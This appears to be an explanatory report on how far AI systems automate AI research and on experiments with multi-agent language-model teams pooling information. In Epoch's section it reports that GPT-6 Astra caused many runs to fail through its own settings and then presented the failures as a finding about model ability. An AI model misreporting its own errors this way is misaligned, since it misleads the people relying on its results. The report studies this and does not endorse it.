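Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. The Associated Press explained in the Los Angeles Times that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This is a higher standard than writing the code, but a person still writes the prompt, so the 26% doesn't show who chose the work.

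Other evidence suggests that people make nearly all the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through to communicating the findings. The amount of text in every phase grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Text share is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, however, since a decision that shapes months of work may take one paragraph to write down. Anthropic found a similar division in its study of Claude Code sessions among users generally, where people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

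Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the models, and outsiders have seldom been able to check them. METR (2026), an independent AI safety research organisation, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey and people's difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them.

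METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. One of them, as he summarised it in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

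### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the standard it applies to employees, where 100% means that handing the task over to AI would be fine.

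In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this is still a failure. If an employee had handed in any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision, and someone has to find each mistake before anyone can fix it. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier items. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

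A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where a model outperformed the experts only a month earlier. The most likely explanation is that the tests require different skills. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and can use the score after each experiment to check its progress. In Epoch's tasks, the model has to decide what matters and when the work is good enough. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that AI has mastered makes AI look further from automating the job. Some of the remaining tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with building models.

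### Is judgement the missing part?

People who doubt that AI will soon drive its own development often say it lacks the judgement to decide what is worth doing. Even if a system can do everything else, they argue, it remains an assistant, and progress still depends on people having the right ideas. Thickstun told the Associated Press that years of attempts to have AI models train and improve other AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre replied, in effect, that the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

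Automating research labour may also make judgement more valuable. If agents can write up and code ten times as many experiments but the company has the same number of chips, most of those experiments can't run, so choosing well among them matters more. Anthropic says something like this is already happening, with staff producing far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that judgement about which problems to choose matters less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work by handing over everything else.

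The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. It requires only the delegation that companies already report, and it holds even if people keep making the choices. The claim about breakthroughs is weaker, because breakthroughs can be important even if they are rare. Much of the incremental work since the Transformer has consisted of improving it. Anthropic doesn't measure how much progress came from rare ideas and how much from steady refinement, so both sides can cite the same history as support. TasteVal's experts reached their best results without inventing anything, but they were working on short problems that someone else had set.

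Anthropic suggests that judgement may not remain a human strength, and that AI may eventually acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. The recent gains on the next-step study and on TasteVal support this for judgement within a given problem. Extra thinking can also provide some of this judgement. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose as Jaffe and Sherburn let it think more, and in the most thorough setting it commonly predicted results in advance and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment.

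Choosing problems may be harder to learn because the feedback comes slowly. An experiment on one chip gives its result within hours, so developers can score the choice of experiment and train on it. It may take years to see whether a line of research was worth starting, and by then many other things will have influenced the outcome. That makes it hard to build a benchmark for choosing problems, let alone a reward for training it. Anthropic accepts that today's training methods may never produce this skill.

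Those who treat judgement as decisive have a strong case about when AI could build its successor without people. But judgement is a poor guide to when the effects begin, because AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility.

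## Can agents combine what each of them knows?

Pooling information doesn't require AI that can do research. A group of agents may together already hold every fact needed for a decision, but those facts have to reach the agent that decides, in a form it can use. Groups of language models often fail at this, even on easy problems.

### How separate pieces of evidence add up

Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents each read a different sensor. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and the sensors err independently. If the machine is faulty, the chance that all three sensors report a fault is 0.7³, or 0.343. If the machine is sound, the chance is 0.3³, or 0.027. A unanimous report of a fault is therefore 12.7 times as likely if the machine is faulty. It raises the probability of a fault from 50% to about 93%, whereas a single agent's reading would raise it only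 to 70%.

The agents can get this result without sharing their readings. Each can report its own probability of a fault, 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three odds gives (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is 93% again. Averaging the three reports would give only 70%, the same as one agent's report alone.

Simple multiplication goes wrong if the agents also share some evidence. Suppose all three know that an inspection, which is right 75% of the time, found a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, so each agent's own odds are now 3 × 7/3, or 7 to 1. Multiplying these gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. The correct rule divides out the repeats:

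*O* = (*O*₁ × *O*₂ × … × *O*ₙ) / *O*_Sⁿ⁻¹

Here *O*₁ is the first agent's odds, *n* is the number of agents and *O*_S is the odds from the shared evidence alone. In the example, 343 / 3² is about 38 to 1, or 97%.

Chu and Shen (2026) tried this task on two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* The rule gave exactly the right probability for all 32 combinations of readings, while averaging and uncorrected multiplication did worse. The rule works only if the sensors' errors are independent, so it would fail for copies of one model that read the same page, because their errors are correlated.

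### When probabilities carry no information

Suppose a customer has ordered one of two types of connector, and the warehouse has delivered one of the two. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it knows about. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, because neither fact affects the probability without the other. If they instead tell each other the types, both will know whether the delivery matches the order.

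Chu and Shen also tested a longer version that added a capacity and a temperature rating to both the order and the product. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. If a higher rating satisfies a lower requirement, about 72% of the possible combinations are mismatches, so always answering "no match" would score about as well as combining the probabilities. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so a more capable model would not have done better by sending probabilities.

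The amount of information lost can be calculated in advance. Chu and Shen did this for nine versions of a sensor task in which some clues were useless until combined. They measured the loss on a scale where a coin-toss guess scores 0.69, and the results from the model with 27 billion weights were within 0.02 of the prediction every time.

### Asking before answering

An agent may also have too many facts to send and no way to tell which ones matter. Suppose one agent has a repair manual that lists, for each of 64 error codes, whether the machine needs servicing. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. If the agent with the manual can't ask which code it is, it has to send all 64 yes-or-no entries, or 64 bits. If the other agent names the code first, which takes 6 bits, the reply takes only one more. With 1,024 codes, sending every entry takes 1,024 bits, while naming the code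 and replying takes 11. Asking saves nothing if both agents can already see the code.

Chu and Shen tested this with a limit of 64 tokens (fragments of text) per case. When one agent named the code first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed rule instead sent as many entries as would fit, they got 74 right. Those messages contained the needed entry in only 29 cases, so the reader often had to guess.

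However, much of that message consisted of labels. When a program packed the manual into a compact code, all 64 entries fitted within the limit, and sending the whole manual worked as well as asking. But a compact message can be hard to read. With 1,024 entries and a higher limit, the larger model received the whole manual but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when it could reason for up to eight times as long.

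These experiments separate three reasons why a group can fail even though its members together have all the facts. The message format may lose information, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the reader may misuse the right ones. These failures have different remedies. For instance, longer reasoning helped with the compact manual, but it can't help with the connectors if the agents exchange only probabilities.

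When agents failed, it was often because they picked the wrong facts to share. When the agents discussed the longer connector task instead of following a fixed rule, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. In each failed discussion, the agents left out a fact that mattered, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The test's rules were partly responsible, since the first speaker had three facts that mattered but was advised to send at most two. In the manual task, Google's small Gemma 4 model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first didn't improve its results.

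### A hidden profile

In Chu and Shen's tasks, the agents know the rules for dividing the facts. A harder test is whether agents will volunteer what they know without being told that the others lack it. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised such a test for people in 1985, called the hidden profile. The facts that everyone in the group knows favour a wrong answer, and the members can find the right one only by combining their private facts.

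*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people.

| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels are ready with supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute |
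| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails. The school is usable but lacks privacy | Nothing |

On the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice, and each private fact alone does little to change that. The river is high but hasn't yet covered the bridge, and a release from the dam might not matter if the river were low. Together, the high river and the release mean that the bridge is about to flood. Likewise, the truck and the fire together suggest that the tunnel is blocked. The right answer is therefore North Hill, by the driveway.

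People find this hard too. On three tasks like this one, Li and colleagues found that 12.5% of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. The model was therefore better than people at solving the tasks when it had all the facts, but worse at pooling them.

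### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share.

Across 15 models, when the facts were divided among agents, they chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone poorly predicted how well its copies pooled their facts. In these tasks, the facts given to every agent always point to a wrong answer, so the 30.1% doesn't estimate how groups do on ordinary questions.

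To find where the groups failed, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and changed how the agents communicated.

| What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with another agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent disclosed all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

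The problem nearly disappeared when all the facts were disclosed, so these models could use the private facts once they saw them. They failed mainly because they didn't bring those facts into the discussion. Agents tended to repeat what everyone knew and agree on an answer before the private facts came out. The more successful ones noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

Encouraging agents to share what they knew helped only somewhat. In tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling the agents that their information differed brought accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything brought it to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably improve accuracy, which was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Asking one of four agents to argue against the others roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

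The structured exchange in the table worked better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. The method probably works because it makes every agent contribute evidence before the group settles on an answer.

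Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, though groups of six gained more than groups of five. Each group size had different tasks, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

### Why agents keep quiet

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model mathematically when discussion can lead a group to the right answer even though most of its agents start out wrong. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees will, with probability *c*, withhold its view and state the majority's answer. It then comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. If the agent states its own view instead, the open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ is the net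 rate at which this moves them towards the right answer.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority changes in each round by a factor of

1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × γ

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when *c* is below a critical value, *c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*). If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so the group can recover if agents withhold their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If agents adopt the majority view more readily, so that *a* is 0.9, the critical value falls to 0.4.

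Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine AI models on hidden-profile tasks by comparing what each agent told the group with what it said when asked privately. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its critical value. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

When the researchers made agents built on four models always go along with the majority, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Making the agents always state their own view helped only GPT-4o mini. Agents built on the other three models already said in public what they answered in private.

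Models that reason before answering often stated their disagreement, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily. They tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Turning off reasoning in the same models increased the gain from discussion. This may not hold in freer conversation, because agents in this experiment could post only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round.

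### Do newer models pool facts better?

HiddenBench's results come from older models in the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generations. In October 2026, Siboni, Springer and Rostami ran the benchmark on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights (*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, 2026). Groups of 16 agents that exchanged ordinary messages had an accuracy of 6% to 16%, so the problem persists, at least in small models.

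Siboni and colleagues then put a program called a router between the agents. The agents write messages as before. When an agent restates one of its original facts, the router forwards only that fact, once per round, to every agent that lacks it, and leaves out the sender's reasoning and answer. In the evacuation task, agents would read about the dam and the fire instead of reading repeatedly that West City has hotels and is the best choice.

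With the router, the same seven models scored between 76% and 89%. The router also improved the results of two newer commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. All these models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the tests don't show how well the strongest models pool facts when they can reason at length.

Scores also fell much less with group size when agents used the router. With it, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights scored between 80% and 86% in groups of 4 to 64 agents. With ordinary messages, an Olmo model with 7 billion weights scored 23% in groups of 4 and 8% in groups of 64. Groups with the router used 10% to 46% fewer tokens, because a forwarded fact is much shorter than a message.

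Siboni and colleagues compared the router with four earlier methods, including the structured exchange that had done so well with GPT-4.1, on HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks. In groups of the two main small models, the router beat the best of the four by 36 to 74 percentage points. The structured exchange therefore seems less dependable than its results with GPT-4.1 suggested. Forwarding facts automatically may suit weak models better than asking them to decide what to share.

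But the router needs conditions that many real groups lack. It has a list of each agent's facts as separate sentences, so it can identify which facts each agent is missing. It can't forward a fact until the holder has mentioned it, and it doesn't check whether the fact is true or relevant. Forwarding everything is manageable with a handful of sentences. With thousands of documents, the system would have to select which facts to forward, and the obvious rules for doing so aren't safe. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that a group's memory should not, by default, favour facts that few members hold or facts that seem most relevant.

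### Steering the discussion

Another remedy is to keep the conversation but add a moderator. In Babu, Kaur and colleagues' *Consilience* (2026), a controller runs the discussion without answering the question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller assesses how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, and whether the group is becoming confident too soon.

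It then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute if it has said little. It asks the agent that disagrees most with the group for challenges and explanations. It asks the agent that has spoken least for new facts, because that agent is the most likely to have facts left to share.

Before a request takes effect, the system tries out each alternative from the same point in the conversation. If the controller's choice scores worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin, the system uses that alternative instead. Babu and colleagues set the margin from earlier discussions so that the controller's choice will fall within it with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies only to a score for the state of the discussion, which includes uncertainty and repetition, so the answer may still be wrong.

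On HiddenBench, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, while discussion in a fixed speaking order averaged 26%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43.1% with the fixed order and 100% with the controller. Scores fell most when the controller no longer asked quiet agents to speak, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the main difficulty is getting agents to share facts that only they know.

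Groups run by the rule-based controller also beat a single agent with all the facts for 11 of the 12 models, by 13 percentage points on average across all 12. Babu and colleagues suggest that models use evidence better when it arrives in stages and they have to resolve their disagreements. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The single agents answered without discussion, whereas the controlled groups had several rounds of it and tried out many messages that never reached the transcript. The scores also don't seem to come from the same tasks. The controlled scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a test on 45 tasks, while DeepSeek's score of 95.4% with all the facts corresponds to 62 out of 65. We would need to compare groups and single agents using equal compute to tell whether a group is worthwhile when one agent could see everything.

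### More accurate probabilities

Agents sometimes can't pass on their facts, because the material is too long or because another agent couldn't interpret it. Probabilities are useless in the connector example, but they can carry a surprising amount when each fact changes them. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show this with two agents, Alice and Bob, and a yes-or-no question. The probability that the answer is yes is

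*p* = 0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

where each *b* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob knows *b*₂. Suppose *b*₁ and *b*₃ are 1 and *b*₂ is −1, which makes *p* 0.45, so "no" is the better answer.

Alice can't work out the last two terms without *b*₂, and they average zero, so she reports 0.70. Bob can tell from this that *b*₁ is 1. He works out that the next term is −0.15 and reports 0.55. Alice can then tell that *b*₂ is −1, so she subtracts the last 0.10 and gets 0.45, the right probability, though they have told each other only their probability estimates.

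This fails if they exchange only their preferred answers. Alice says yes, and Bob, whose probability is 0.55, says yes too. He would have said yes whatever *b*₂ was, so Alice learns nothing and they stay with the wrong answer. In this example, exchanging answers leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

The method requires accurate numbers, but language models' stated probabilities are often biased. Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on small mazes in which each of two agents could see only half the squares. Exchanging stated probabilities worked slightly better than naming a preferred move for GPT-4.1 mini, and about as well or worse for the other three models.

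The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct the probabilities, so that moves given a 70% chance would be right about 70% of the time. After four rounds of messages, agents with corrected probabilities solved at least twice as many mazes as agents with the raw ones. For at least one model, much of the improvement had little to do with pooling. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for moving up or left did about as well as the trained correction. GPT-5 did slightly better with the correction than with the crude rule, which suggests that the numbers themselves were of some use.

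Sending more text did not help. When Shi and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano pass on their full responses, both models solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Two language models can also communicate without words. As a model reads, it computes sets of numbers for each fragment of text and stores them for later use in a key-value cache. The cache reflects how the model has interpreted the text so far. An agent could pass its cache to another agent instead of writing a message. Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models need an adapter, a small trained network that converts one model's numbers into the other's.

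In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such adapters for Qwen3 models of different sizes. They first used two copies of one model to test how much of the cache one must pass to the other. A receiver that could see the question, and so could solve the problem by itself, still got 88% of grade-school mathematics problems right with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. An agent that depends on another for its facts therefore needs most of the cache.

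Their test of pooling used three agents and questions that required facts from two documents. Two agents each read one of the documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, before anyone had asked a question. A third agent then received the question and had to answer it from what the other two passed on. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct one exactly.

| Size of the two readers → size of the answering model (billions of weights) | Readers' documents passed on as text | Internal states passed on | One model given all the documents |
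|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 4 | 23.8% | 56.0% | 35.9% |
| 4 → 8 | 47.5% | 57.8% | 53.5% |
| 14 → 4 | 23.8% | 39.1% | 35.9% |

The first row shows the largest gain over a single model, and the other two show smaller gains. In the text condition, the readers forwarded their documents in full, so the answering model had the same evidence as the single model but used it less well. Passing internal states seems to have helped the answering model use the evidence.

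Training may explain part of this, because Chen and colleagues trained the adapters, but not the models that read text, on about 20,000 examples of the same kind of task. A fairer test would train both on those examples. Caches are also much larger than written messages. In the team's two-agent tests, a cache took up 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 or 4 kilobytes for a written message. People also can't read a cache to check what one agent has told another.

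Names and numbers are especially easy to lose when internal states pass between models from different developers. The internal states may convey that a film's director was born in a certain city, but not which director or which city. *XBRIDGE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends the original words along with the internal states to address this. The researchers had a Llama model read a document and a Qwen2.5 model answer questions about it, then measured how much the answers overlapped with the correct wording.

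Qwen2.5 scored 24.6% with no communication, 30.3% with internal states alone, 56.5% with the original words alone and 78.8% with both. The researchers then replaced the answer throughout the document, for example changing Christopher Nolan to Bong Joon Ho. When they changed the name only in the internal states, the new name never appeared in Qwen2.5's answers. When they changed it only in the words, the new name appeared in 37 answers out of 100 and the old one in 5, so the words determined which name came out.

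Chen and colleagues' adapters evidently kept many names intact without this help, since their agents often produced exact answers. Their models came from one family and passed on the whole cache, whereas XBridge takes only the states from the sender's last layer. Chen and colleagues also tried an adapter between families, from a Mistral model to a Qwen3 one, with the question hidden from the receiver. In that test, sending internal states worked better than sending text on the three kinds of question used in training and worse on three others.

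XBridge also sends the receiving model the entire document, which makes it less of a communication method than it first appears. When Qwen2.5 read the document itself, it scored 78.4% on the same questions, close to its score with XBridge. Across seven benchmarks, the average was 63.2% with XBridge and 55.2% without it, so the sender's internal states seem to add something. But the method can't help when a document's owner won't release it or when the document is too long for the receiving model.

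## Does a team of agents beat one agent with the same budget?

Teams of agents often score higher than a single agent, but they also tend to use more computing power. If five agents discuss a question for three rounds, the model runs 15 times. One agent might improve just as much if it answered the question 15 times or thought for 15 times as long. A fair comparison gives both sides the same budget, and researchers have to specify what the budget measures, because two systems that write the same amount of text can still differ in price and in how long the user waits.

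The question is most interesting when one agent could see all the material, because otherwise, as in the hidden-profile tasks, the agents have to pool their information somehow.

### The claim that intelligence is social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could do more than any member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the wider economy. The paper calls the common picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one machine improves itself until it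 far surpasses everyone, almost certainly wrong.

Language models learn from the written record of this cooperation, so Evans and colleagues expect the next large advance in AI to come from large societies of people and AI agents. They recommend putting as much work into institutions for agents as into the agents.

This history is better evidence about people than about AI. Nobody can enlarge a human brain, so people had few ways to become more capable other than working together. AI developers can also build a larger model or run it for longer.

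The network scientist Petter Holme doubts the analogy for a different reason. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he replies that groups can make their members stupider as well as smarter. Academic science, for example, gets less from each extra unit of effort than it used to. The two effects may now roughly cancel out, in which case more interaction would not make people or agents much more capable. Holme says nobody knows whether the effects cancel out, and wants researchers to find out instead of arguing from human society.

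### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. The researchers used another model to search the written reasoning for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, disagreement, and reconciliation.

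DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective, after adjustment for length. Kim, Lai and colleagues call this internal exchange a "society of thought".

Researchers tested whether a conversational style helps by changing the internal activity of a smaller model while it played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening a pattern of activity associated with words such as "Oh!", which express surprise in conversation, raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8%. However, strengthening it also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, so the benefit may have come from more checking, with the conversational style as a side effect.

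The researchers also trained small models on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Conversational features became more common even though nothing rewarded them directly. Models first trained on example dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of Countdown training, a Qwen model scored about 38% if it had started with dialogues, compared with 28% if it had started with monologues. For a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

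These results suggest that arguing with itself is a good way for a model to reason. They are weaker evidence for building teams, because a single model got the benefit without exchanging messages with other agents.

### Why messages cannot add information

The main theoretical case against teams comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team writes using only *C*. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

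*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a summary of a report can't contain more information about the answer than the report does. An ideal agent with the full report could write the same summary and answer from that, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that the single agent has access to everything the team uses, including any private records and test results, and makes perfect use of it. But a real model can overlook a fact it has been given, and discussion might bring that fact to its attention. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) therefore points out in *PACE*, a proposed method for fair comparisons, that the inequality can't settle whether debate beats repeated attempts with the same budget. Experiments are needed to answer that question.

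Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts. They gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. In one team design, agents worked through the steps of a problem in a chain. In others, agents took specialist roles such as solver and sceptic, debated each other, or made separate attempts that a judge then assessed. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

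| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Chain | Specialist roles | Debate | Attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned. The single agent had the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens up, but by 10,000 tokens three of these teams were within a point of it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate often scored highest on the harder set of questions, although Gemini's token counts are only approximate.

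The chain of agents tended to explore more widely than the single agent. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, but it missed 124 that the single agent solved, often because it had drifted from the question.

### Voting and correlated errors

In the simplest team, several agents answer independently, and the team gives the most common answer. This works well unless the agents make correlated errors, as copies of one model tend to.

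Suppose each agent is wrong 30% of the time. On half of all questions, something they share, such as a gap in their training, makes them all give the same answer, and on the rest their errors are independent. The table compares their error rate after a majority vote with that of agents whose errors are always independent.

| Number of agents | Errors always independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
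| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% |
| 11 | 8% | 19% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 15% |

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express this as

*E*(*N*) = *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) × *B*(*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the error rate of a vote among *N* agents, *ε* is each agent's own error rate, *ρ* is the share of questions on which they all give the same answer, and *B*(*N*) is the chance that most of *N* independent agents are wrong. More voters reduce only *B*(*N*). The first term stays at 0.5 × 30%, or 15%, however many agents vote.

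The same budget could instead let one agent think for longer. In this example, that beats any number of voters if the agent's error rate eventually levels off at 10%, but a large enough vote does better if the rate levels off at 20%.

Using different models should reduce the shared errors, but it may not make the vote more accurate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed a Llama model with a Qwen model, their correct answers became less correlated, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

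### Debate against voting

In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. A good argument can correct a mistake, but a bad one can spread it. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents are right, the round changes that share by

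(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

With *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, a group that is 50% right gains 10 percentage points, while a group that is 80% right loses 2. Debate stops helping once 75% of the agents are right. In reality *a* and *b* would depend on how many agents already held each view, so this is only a rough guide.

Many studies compare debate with a single attempt by one agent, which makes debate look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example from work by Choi and colleagues, who tested 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, one attempt scored 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, but a vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate scored 74.7%. The debate used more computation than the vote and lost part of the gain from having five answers.

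Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies for the same problem. In 318 cases, the studies compared a team with both a single attempt and repeated attempts by one agent. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against repeated attempts. Most of those 53 gains were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Against repeated attempts or a baseline with matched resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably understates how well teams do in the wider literature. The nine studies also include Tran and Kiela's experiments, so this review isn't fully independent of their results.

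In a new experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion weights, debated 250 exam-style questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens, though the difference in scores was well within the margin of error. Debate had a clearer effect on how often all five agents agreed on a wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treated unanimity as a sign of correctness would therefore wrongly trust an answer about seven times as often after a debate.

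### When one agent loses track

A single agent has less of an advantage when it uses its context badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still beat the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it, which suggests that misleading material does more harm than extra length.

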